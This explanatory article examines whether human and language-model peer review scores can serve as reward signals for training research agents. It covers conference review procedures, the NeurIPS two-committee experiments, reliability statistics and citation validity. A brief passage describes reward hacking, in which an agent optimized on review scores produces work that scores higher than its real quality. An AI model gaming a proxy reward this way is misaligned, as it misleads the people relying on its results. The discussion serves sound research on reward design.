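# Peer Review and Language-Model Reviewers as Reward Signals for Research Quality: Reliability, Bias and Manipulation

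## What is a proxy reward, and why would review scores serve as one?

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for a quality people care about but cannot measure in time. Developers of AI systems use such scores to decide which outputs to keep and which behaviour to reinforce. For scientific research, one candidate is the verdict of peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before publication and judge whether a journal or conference should accept it. A language model can also act as the reviewer.

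This question has become practical because AI agents (language models that plan and carry out many steps on their own) now attempt whole research projects. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys systems that pick a problem, write the code, run the experiments and draft the manuscript. To train such an agent to do better research, developers need a number that rises with the quality of the research.

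### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences. Two of the largest, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), have similar review procedures. Authors submit an anonymous manuscript, which at NeurIPS can be up to nine pages, plus references and appendices. The organizers reject some papers for breaking the rules and send the rest to reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers that year.

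Three reviews per paper is a common standard. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), which apply to research on language technology, set a standard of three reviews and one summary per paper. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for 19,525 valid submissions in its retrospective on the 2026 conference, or roughly four reviews per paper.

NeurIPS (2026) asks main-track reviewers to summarize each paper, discuss its strengths and weaknesses, and score it. Reviewers rate quality (roughly, technical soundness), clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 each, the paper overall from 1 to 6, and their own confidence from 1 to 5. An overall 6 means a technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact. A 3 and a 4 both mean a technically solid paper, and the choice between them depends only on whether the reviewer thinks the reasons to reject outweigh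 the reasons to accept. Whether a solid paper lands above or below the middle of the scale therefore depends on how one person weighs, say, a clever idea against a limited evaluation.

The reviews then go to an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs them and recommends a decision. At NeurIPS in 2026, the chair first tells the authors in a short note which objections matter most. The authors reply in writing, the reviewers and the chair discuss the reply, and reviewers may change their scores. The chair then writes a final summary with a recommendation and discusses it with a more senior colleague. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers for 2026, which was 27.4% of valid submissions, or 39% of those left after authors withdrew some and the organizers rejected others before the decision.

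NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says that area chairs' judgment about how to combine reviews largely determines the conference programme. The handbook also tells area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and to read the comments carefully. But anyone who turns reviews into a training signal will usually keep the scores and drop the text.

### How a score improves an agent

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n selection, which leaves the agent unchanged. The agent produces n candidates, the judge scores each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

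Reinforcement learning changes the agent. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, use a common version of it to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model receives a research goal and writes a group of candidate ideas, and a judge gives each idea $j$ a reward $r_j$. The training algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each idea,

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

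where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Finally the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that ideas with a positive advantage become more likely and ideas with a negative one less likely.

If four drafts score 3, 4, 4 and 5, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The model shifts toward whatever sets the last draft apart from the first. That could be a better experiment or a more confident abstract, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. If the judge gives all four drafts the same score, the model learns nothing from the group.

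The judge in such a set-up is often a reward model, which learns to predict human judgments so that its score can serve as the reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this method, which developers use to make chatbots helpful, with training on tasks that have a checkable answer. Developers can check a mathematics solution against an answer key and a program by running its tests, so those tasks don't need a model of human judgment.

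Either way, the score has to arrive by the end of the training episode (one attempt at the task) or very soon after. The next round of attempts should come from the improved model, which can't be trained until the scores are in. If each round of scores took three years to come back, a run of a hundred rounds would take 300 years. Training also requires many scores. The training set of Kale and colleagues holds 34,990 pairs of goals and ideas. With their group size of four new ideas per goal, a single pass through it would require about 140,000 scores, nearly twice the number of reviews that 18,000 people wrote for ICLR 2026. Best-of-n selection needs only n scores per task, but no one can choose an output until they arrive.

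### Why the worth of research arrives late

Programs can check some research automatically. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, accepts or rejects a proof within the episode. Ding and colleagues also point to FunSearch, a system that found new mathematics by running every program that a language model proposed through an automatic evaluator. They rank formal verifiers highest among verification signals, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and the opinions of models in the lowest band. Much machine-learning research has no signal from the upper part of that ranking that can settle its main claims.

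An agent might write a paper on a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. The paper reports that the new optimizer reaches the same result as AdamW, the usual choice, in half the training steps, and the experiments look sound.

Claims that an optimizer is faster than AdamW are common. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers with their claimed speedups over AdamW, eight of which are exactly twofold. Reviewers have no time to test such claims, but Wen, Hall and colleagues did so by tuning eleven optimizers separately, including AdamW, and comparing them on language models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at the largest size the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

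Much of the claimed gain had come from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had borrowed their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model by changing one of those settings, the learning rate. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a controlled benchmark on a different family of models, similarly found no alternative that beat AdamW on two of its tasks once AdamW was tuned as carefully.

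So a sceptical reviewer would have been right about most of these papers. But one of the ten optimizers, Muon, became widely used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the large language models GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with Muon or a variant of it. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that Muon uses computing power roughly twice as efficiently as AdamW on models of several billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with an advantage of 1.1 times that shrinks as models grow. Another benchmark from the same period ranked Muon below two rivals. Wen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with their own benchmark largely to batch size (how much data the model sees before each adjustment).

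The optimizer Muon dates from 2024. Two years later, it is fairly clear from who uses it that it is useful, but the size of its advantage is still disputed. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, explains that the original papers cannot settle such questions because they differ in model size, data, hardware and tuning effort. A reported gain may therefore reflect a better optimizer, a badly tuned baseline, an effect that exists only at small scale, or a more efficient implementation. A careful reviewer can suspect any of these, but finding out requires experiments by other people, so an agent whose reward depended on the answer would still not have received it.

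Optimizers are also a fairly easy case, because people agree on what to measure. For a new theory or research question, there may be no experiment that would settle its worth, even after several years.

### Why reviews look like an answer

Reviews are quick by comparison. According to NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), reviewers received their papers on May 29 and authors learned the decision sixteen weeks later, on September 18. Only part of that time is needed for reviewing, for which NeurIPS (2026) allowed four weeks this year. That is still too slow for a training episode. An LLM reviewer is a large language model, alone or inside a larger system, that reads a paper and writes a review, usually with a score. It can do this in minutes.

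Reviews also assess the whole paper, whereas a benchmark result is only one number in it. ICLR (2025) tells reviewers to identify the problem a paper tackles and to judge whether the approach is well motivated and placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and how much the work matters. It adds that a paper can deserve acceptance without beating the best existing results. Benchmark scores alone don't reward an agent for choosing an interesting problem, but review scores in principle can.

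But reviewers assess only the paper, which leaves out some of the research behind it. NeurIPS does not require them to read the supplementary material, and the middle rating on its confidence scale is for reviewers who did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. In the optimizer example, the tuning of the baseline may be described only in an appendix, or not at all.

The third attraction is the supply of data. Many conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview and publish the results. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, which draws on OpenReview, has ratings for 19,814 submissions, including thousands that were rejected or withdrawn. Researchers have turned such records into training sets. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists one with 79,000 expert reviews and another that pairs 27,000 papers with 99,000 reviews. No comparable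 archive records whether each paper's findings held up.

A reward model trained on these archives would inherit their flaws. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if their authors opt in, so its public record heavily overrepresents accepted work. ICLR publishes more evenly, but in 2026 a leak of reviewers' identities led it to reset every score to its value before the authors' replies, so that year's scores omit any changes the replies would have prompted. ICLR also let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it, and ran two detectors to flag reviews that looked wholly machine-written, so a model trained on recent human reviews is probably learning in part from other models.

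Developers have nonetheless used review scores as rewards. Wu and colleagues describe CycleResearcher, in which a model that learned to imitate reviewers' scores supplies the reward for a second model that writes papers. Others use different proxies. The reward model in *TIGER* (2026) predicts a particular researcher's taste. Kale and colleagues and Tong and colleagues train theirs on citations, the references that later papers make to a work. Citations accumulate slowly, but a model can learn from papers old enough to have collected them and then predict, within the episode, how much a new idea would be cited. The prediction is still a guess based on the text. The reward model of Kale and colleagues assigned ideas to the correct one of five levels of citation impact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5 without special training.

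### What a good judge would need

Two properties of a judge are easy to confuse. Reliability is how far independent judgments of the same paper agree. Validity is how far a judgment tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A judge can have either without the other:

- A judge who scores every paper by the length of its reference list gives the same paper the same score every time, and the score says little about the research.
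- A panel whose members each see the true quality but add a large random error will disagree about almost every paper, yet its average over many members comes out right.

Adding reviewers to a panel reduces the effect of their random errors, but it doesn't correct a judge who scores papers by counting references. A reward must be both valid and consistent. Consistency matters because training usually uses only one or a few scores per attempt, too few for random errors to average out. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) notes that verdicts on papers shift with the choice of model and the wording of the prompt, and that the resulting inconsistent rewards make training unstable. NeurIPS has twice tested the consistency of human reviewers directly by having two committees judge the same papers.

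Agreement and accuracy on existing papers are not enough to make review scores a good reward, because training changes the papers being scored. Goodhart's law holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes the target of optimization. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) met a simple form of this problem in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, where AI agents designed programs for a hard logic puzzle. Speed on small puzzles is easy to measure and seems like a sensible score, but a program that is fast with 100 variables may slow down badly beyond 1,000. A search that rewards small-scale speed can therefore fill up with programs that fail at the sizes people care about. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the quality it stands for. It requires no intent to deceive, because a search that keeps whatever scores well will find work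 that scores better than its quality warrants, if any is within reach.

Human authors also write with reviewers in mind, so ordinary papers and optimized ones differ only in degree. But a person gets a handful of reviews a year, while an agent in training can get thousands in a day. An evaluation of any judge of research must therefore measure how accurately the judge scores ordinary papers and how accurate it remains on papers optimized to raise its scores.

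## How often do two review committees reach the same decision?

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of its papers through two separate committees. Both times, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### The 2014 experiment

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme in 2014, describe their experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions, about a tenth, for review by two committees. They split the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered every subject. Authors replied to each committee separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. The area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates, which may have made them slightly kinder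 to those papers.

Four papers dropped out. Of the other 166, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the remaining 43, or 25.9%. This was close to what people expected. Cortes had guessed 25%, Lawrence 20%, and the median answer in a public forecast was about 30%. The small overlap between the lists of accepted papers was the surprise. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists, so rerunning the review would have replaced about half of the programme.

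That figure of one half is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 papers. In the talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, Lawrence (2015) estimated that between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers would be accepted again if the review were repeated. If the committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, 25% would have been accepted again.

### The 2021 repeat

In 2021 NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions, more than five times as many as in 2014, and many people complained that this growth had made reviewing noisier. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how that year's programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They again duplicated a random tenth of the papers, assigned each of these papers two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers,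 and divided the reviewers at random between the two copies. This time nobody on the committees knew about the experiment. Authors learned of it just before they saw their reviews.

The outcomes for the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review at that point were:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepted** | 99 | 107 |
| **First committee did not accept** | 96 | 580 |

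The committees disagreed on 107 + 96 = 203 papers, or 23.0%. Whether that is a lot depends on how often they would have disagreed by luck. They accepted 206 and 195 papers, an average of 22.7%. If both had accepted that share at random, the probability of a split on any one paper would have been

$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 = 0.351$$

where the 2 is there because either committee can be the one that accepts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, compares the two figures:

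$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{0.230}{0.351} \approx 0.34$$

Kappa is 0 when two committees agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so the NeurIPS committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same calculation for 2014, with an acceptance rate of 25%, gives 0.31. Reviewing was noisy in both years, but there is no sign that the conference's growth made it noisier.

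On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted and accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. Both figures count the same 203 disagreements. They differ because rejected papers outnumber accepted ones by more than three to one, so the same number of disagreements is a much larger share of the accepted papers.

Two features of the experiment could have distorted these numbers, though probably not by much. The 580 papers in the last cell include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and the analysis counts each of these as an agreement. Without them, disagreement rises to 26.6%, but chance disagreement rises too, and kappa is still 0.31. Some authors also put more effort into defending the copy that looked more likely to be accepted. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee with the higher scores. NeurIPS accepted two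 of those 50, so this can't account for many of the disagreements.

Many of the 203 disagreements were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a level. If an acceptance that could move down counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a rejection that could move up counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance, disagreement falls to 16.0%. The 35% chance figure no longer applies, because two random committees would also agree more often under this looser definition.

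### Why greater selectivity makes decisions more arbitrary

The two committees rarely agreed on which papers to highlight. NeurIPS gives a few accepted papers a talk (an "oral") or a shorter highlighted slot (a "spotlight"), and the rest get a poster. Of the 882 duplicated papers, one committee chose 29 as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. Random choices would have produced about one in common (29 × 25 / 882 = 0.8). Of the 25 papers that one committee picked as spotlights, the other rejected 13.

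Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened with intermediate thresholds, using the area chairs' notes on which decisions could move:

| Papers that count as accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of them that the other committee turned down | Same share if both chose at random | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 0.08 |
| Accepted papers, minus posters that could move down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 0.25 |
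| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers, plus rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 0.35 |

The fall in the raw disagreement rate, from 29.4% in the last row to 20.3% in the second, is a misleading sign of improvement because two strict committees will agree to reject most papers whatever they think of them.

The distribution of paper quality explains most of this pattern. Quality varies continuously, with no gap between good and bad papers, and Lawrence points out that the cutoff often falls where papers are most concentrated. A stricter cutoff leaves fewer papers that clearly belong above it, while many papers below it could still be accepted if they happened to get favorable reviewers.

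When two committees accept a smaller share of papers, each turns down more of the other's choices, even if the reviewers are equally noisy. Suppose the committees' average scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.59, the value Beygelzimer and colleagues found for final scores. If each committee accepted the top half of the papers, it would turn down 30% of the other's choices. At the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%, it would turn down 49%, almost exactly what happened. At 3.1%, the rate for orals and spotlights, it would turn down 74%. The observed figure for orals and spotlights was higher, at 88.8%, perhaps because those choices also depend on how broad an audience a paper would interest, or because the sample is so small.

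Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, showed that under the same bell-curve assumption, the share of selected applicants who are not truly among the best depends only on the reliability of the scores and the fraction selected. They used a sample of proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, with an average of about 2.8 reviewers per proposal and 18% of proposals funded. They estimate that about 40% of the proposals selected on such scores would not belong in the true top 18%. This is a lower bound because it assumes that reviewers measure the right thing and err only at random.

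A conference can't make its decisions more meaningful just by accepting fewer papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making NeurIPS much more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary, and that making it more lenient would barely reduce the arbitrariness.

### What a single score consists of

To find out where the inconsistency came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts. They model the score that reviewer $j$ gives to paper $i$ as

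$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that reviewers in general see in paper $i$, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is towards every paper, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of this paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores on a ten-point scale gave variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for individual opinion.

Generosity matters least. The organizers can also estimate it from a reviewer's other scores and subtract it, as NeurIPS chairs have done since at least 2005. After that correction, the shared part makes up

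$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27} \approx 0.50$$

of the variation, which is the basis for the claim that half of a review score is subjective. Cortes and Lawrence call $f_i$ "objective quality", but the model can only identify what reviewers have in common. If they all liked long proofs, that preference would be part of $f_i$ too.

The 50% describes the score of one reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence compare it directly with the correlation between the two committees, which was 0.55, and call the two consistent. But the 0.55 is a correlation between averages, each over about three reviewers, and averages should agree better than single scores do. When $k$ reviewers score a paper independently, averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the individual part by $k$. The reliability of the average is then

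$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

where $r_1$ is the reliability of one reviewer, meaning the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same papers. This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With $r_1 = 0.50$ and three reviewers it gives 0.75, about three standard errors above the 0.55 that Cortes and Lawrence measured. In reverse, a correlation of 0.55 between averages of three implies a reliability of only 0.29 for one reviewer. The 2021 correlation of 0.59 implies 0.32.

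These lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Cortes and Lawrence also ran a simulation in which each paper had three reviewers and half of each score was subjective. It predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first had accepted, and the 2014 experiment was too small to rule that out. The 2021 experiment had five times as many papers and again found that only about half of the accepted papers were accepted by the other committee.

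One possible reason the model overstates how much reviewers share is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other. They read each other's reviews and discuss the paper, so they may come to share an opinion that a different committee would not. If the scores in the model include changes made after discussion, the model would count that opinion as part of $f_i$. In 2021, discussion barely affected agreement *between* committees, where the correlation was 0.575 for initial scores and 0.586 for final ones. If a single reviewer's reliability is really about 0.3, roughly 70% of the variation in one score comes from who wrote the review.

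### How many reviewers would be enough?

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average score under each estimate:

| Number of reviewers | If one reviewer has reliability 0.3 | If one reviewer has reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The first few extra reviewers raise reliability a lot, and later ones raise it much less. A common threshold for "good" reliability is 0.75. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.3, it takes seven reviewers to reach that threshold, more than twice the usual number at a conference. A training set-up that used one human-like score per draft would have only the single-reviewer reliability shown in the top row.

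These figures assume that reviewers make errors independently. If they have discussed the paper, or learned the same habits from the same supervisors, an extra reviewer adds less than the table suggests.

### Journals and grant panels

Agreement between reviewers is similarly low in other fields. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewing that covered 19,443 manuscripts in fields from economics to medicine. The average reliability of one reviewer was 0.34, very close to the figures implied by the NeurIPS experiments. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower agreement, so the true value may be lower. Giving large studies more weight lowers the estimate to 0.23.

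Among the journal studies that reported Cohen's kappa, the average was 0.17, half the NeurIPS value. The journal figure measures agreement between individual reviewers, while the NeurIPS figure measures agreement between committees that each combined several reviews before deciding. The gap therefore doesn't show that journal reviewers are worse.

The most pessimistic result comes from grant reviewing. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among the reviewers. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. In a university news article, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), one of the researchers said reviewers were "internally consistent"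 but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that the NIH had already funded all 25 of those applications. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. If the proposals are all about equally good, that share has to be small, even with careful reviewers. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality, they found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. The estimate dropped to zero when they kept only the best-scoring applications and these made up less than about 70% of the sample.

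This is a good objection, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Erosheva and colleagues selected the best proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which exaggerates the drop. In the experiment by Pier and colleagues, different reviewers had made the selection in an earlier round. Assuming normally distributed scores, choosing the top 18% on three earlier reviews would lower a single reviewer's reliability in a fresh round from 0.34 to about 0.21. The experiment's confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.14, all of it below that estimate. However, some of the applications had been revised before the NIH funded them, which may have made them more alike, and 25 applications is a small sample. The safest reading is that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones to some extent, but are much worse at ranking the strong ones.

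A newer and much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders, and reaching 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. The funder with the lowest reliability also had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores. Its scores all fell within a narrow range, so even small gaps could hide the differences between applications.

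Hesselberg and colleagues also found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and that correcting every score for the reviewer's generosity would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. This fits the small variance in generosity that Cortes and Lawrence found. Most disagreement depends on the particular pairing of reviewer and proposal, so training harsh reviewers to be more lenient would do little to reduce it.

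Discussion doesn't clearly help either. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a presentation to the agency, reports an earlier round of the NIH work in which mock panels scored applications before and after a meeting. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Before the meeting, alpha was 0.08 between individual reviewers. Afterward, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications. The members of each panel had persuaded each other, and a different panel would have settled on different scores. This effect could have inflated the shared part of the scores in the 2014 model.

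### Is disagreement a fault?

An editor who receives a paper on machine learning in medicine may deliberately send it to a statistician and a doctor. If they give it different scores, each may be right about the part they understand. Erosheva and colleagues note that choosing reviewers this way can lower reliability yet improve decisions. One of them, Carole Lee, had earlier argued that such differences can be legitimate. *peer review agreement*, a blog post about Lee's argument, concludes that turning reviews into numbers early and averaging them throws away much of what the reviewers know.

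The Norwegian data give some support for this. Scores from specialists in an application's field differed by about 15% more than those from general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice problems on which informed people reasonably disagree, but funders may also send them the hardest cases. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, an analysis of biomedical grant reviews, found that expertise made almost no difference to whether two reviewers agreed that an application deserved funding. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and 33–35% of the top ones, whether their expertise was high or low.

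The 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives a rough idea of how much disagreement is useful. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of these papers and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair conceded that the other committee was right. The comments also described disputes about how much a contribution mattered, and cases where one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

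Those missed problems are the best argument against treating disagreement as noise. If one of three reviewers finds that the main proof is wrong, that review should decide the outcome, but averaging gives it only a third of the weight. NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of a flaw that the organizers considered fatal. But such cases seem to be a minority. If they were common, people should have acknowledged a missed problem in more than 7% of the answers, even allowing for their reluctance to admit mistakes.

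Hesselberg and colleagues accept that disagreement can be useful, but only up to a point. They compare review to a thermometer, where two readings taken a moment apart can differ by 0.3 °C, but a difference of 3 °C makes them useless, however good the reason for it. If a different set of reviewers would probably have reversed the decision, the choice of reviewers matters more than the proposal. The NeurIPS decisions to accept do badly by that standard, since one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

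Some of this disagreement may be avoidable. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers often agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently, with one caring most about rigour and another about originality. They suggest collecting a separate score for each criterion and letting the programme committee decide how to combine them. NeurIPS now collects such scores but still asks each reviewer for an overall one. Some disagreement would remain in any case. When NeurIPS asked authors in 2021 to rank their own submissions, co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better about a third of the time, even though they knew the work well.

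Cortes and Lawrence also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Any committee will make mistakes, and if it always makes the same ones, it will reject the same kind of paper every year. If reviewers differ, an unfashionable paper rejected by one conference has a reasonable chance at the next.

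## Do review scores predict how research turns out?

Papers with better review scores tend to get more citations later, but the relationship is weak. When accepted and rejected conference papers are analyzed separately, the correlations in the largest studies range from about 0.05 to 0.22. Nearly all of this evidence uses citations as the outcome, which are also an imperfect measure of quality.

### NeurIPS 2014, seven years later

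Cortes and Lawrence also followed up the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, including those outside the two-committee experiment. Seven years later, they counted the citations to each of the 414 accepted papers. They took the logarithm of the counts because a few papers receive thousands of citations and most receive far fewer. The correlation between this logarithm and the average review score was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so they could not distinguish it from zero.

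Cortes and Lawrence then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had been published at other venues and the rest were available only as preprints or standalone PDFs. Among these the correlation was 0.22, clearly above zero. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at recognizing strong ones.

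Pooling accepted and rejected papers makes the correlation between review scores and citations look strong, but acceptance itself probably raises citations, because accepted papers come out earlier and get a conference audience. That is a good reason to analyze the two groups separately, which removes this problem although it introduces a different one.

### How much of the difference is range restriction?

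A correlation shrinks when the sample covers only a narrow range of scores, an effect called range restriction. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from pilot selection. Scores on a screening test correlated at 0.64 with success in pilot training, but at 0.18 among just the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

The accepted NeurIPS papers were roughly the top quarter, so the same thing should happen to them. Let $\rho$ be the correlation across all submissions, and $u$ the standard deviation of scores within a group divided by that of all submissions. If the relationship is equally strong everywhere, the expected correlation within the group is

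$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 u^2}}$$

For bell-shaped scores, $u$ is about 0.73 in the bottom three quarters and 0.49 in the top quarter. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies $\rho \approx 0.29$, which predicts a correlation of 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation is 0.05, which is lower by slightly less than two standard errors when the uncertainty in both correlations is included. This calculation is rough, because area chairs did not follow the scores exactly and almost half of the rejected papers are missing. But it suggests that reviewers may be about equally good at judging papers across the whole range, and that much of the contrast between the two groups comes from range restriction and chance.

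Larger samples point the same way. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, correlated average scores with the logarithm of citations per month for accepted papers that had at least one citation:

| Papers | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 414 | 0.051 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected and traced | 680 | 0.22 |
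| NeurIPS 2021, accepted | 2,285 | 0.085 |
| NeurIPS 2022, accepted | 2,553 | 0.085 |
| NeurIPS 2023, accepted | 2,963 | 0.103 |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 4,920 | 0.148 |

The NeurIPS correlations are tiny, and Hoepner and colleagues call them negligible, but a correlation of 0.085 across more than 2,000 papers is about four standard errors from zero. The 2014 result is compatible with a correlation of that size, which 414 papers were too few to detect.

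### Manuscripts that journals turned down

The best-known evidence that reviewers miss outstanding work comes from medicine. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. They published 62 of the manuscripts, and other journals published 757 more. Manuscripts with more favourable reviews generally drew more citations, but the three leading journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers.

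With so few acceptances, this could easily have happened by chance. If the journals had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published, they would have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time. The result therefore gives no sign that the journals were better than chance at picking the most-cited papers, even though a paper in *The Lancet* starts with a large audience, but it doesn't show that they were worse. Some of the rejections also came from editors, not reviewers. Twelve of the 15 most-cited papers had been rejected by at least one journal without being sent for review, which can happen to a good study because it is off-topic. *Peer review effectiveness* (EASE, 2016), a digest for science editors, repeats the study's warning that methods that raise average quality may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

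The evidence from economics is more favourable. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study by Card and DellaVigna, who could trace rejected papers because economists usually post drafts before publication. Papers with better reviewer recommendations were more likely to be among the 2% most cited. Higher-scoring papers also did better among those that were rejected, so the boost from publication in a top journal can't fully explain the result.

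*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares papers with others in the same journal, which partly controls for the journal's audience. Manuscripts that an earlier journal had rejected received on average 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Editors and reviewers together evidently noticed something that also affected how readers later received the papers.

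### The dispute over NIH grants

Two analyses of the same set of NIH grants seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Li and Agha examined 137,215 research grants funded between 1980 and 2008, each with a percentile score from peer review (lower is better). They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, experience, earlier grants and institution. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 15% fewer citations to the resulting papers, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. The scores therefore seemed to predict the biggest successes especially well.

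In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) analyzed the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the score accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations. It ranked a random grant with above-median citations ahead of a random grant from the other half 54% of the time (an AUC of 0.54), compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

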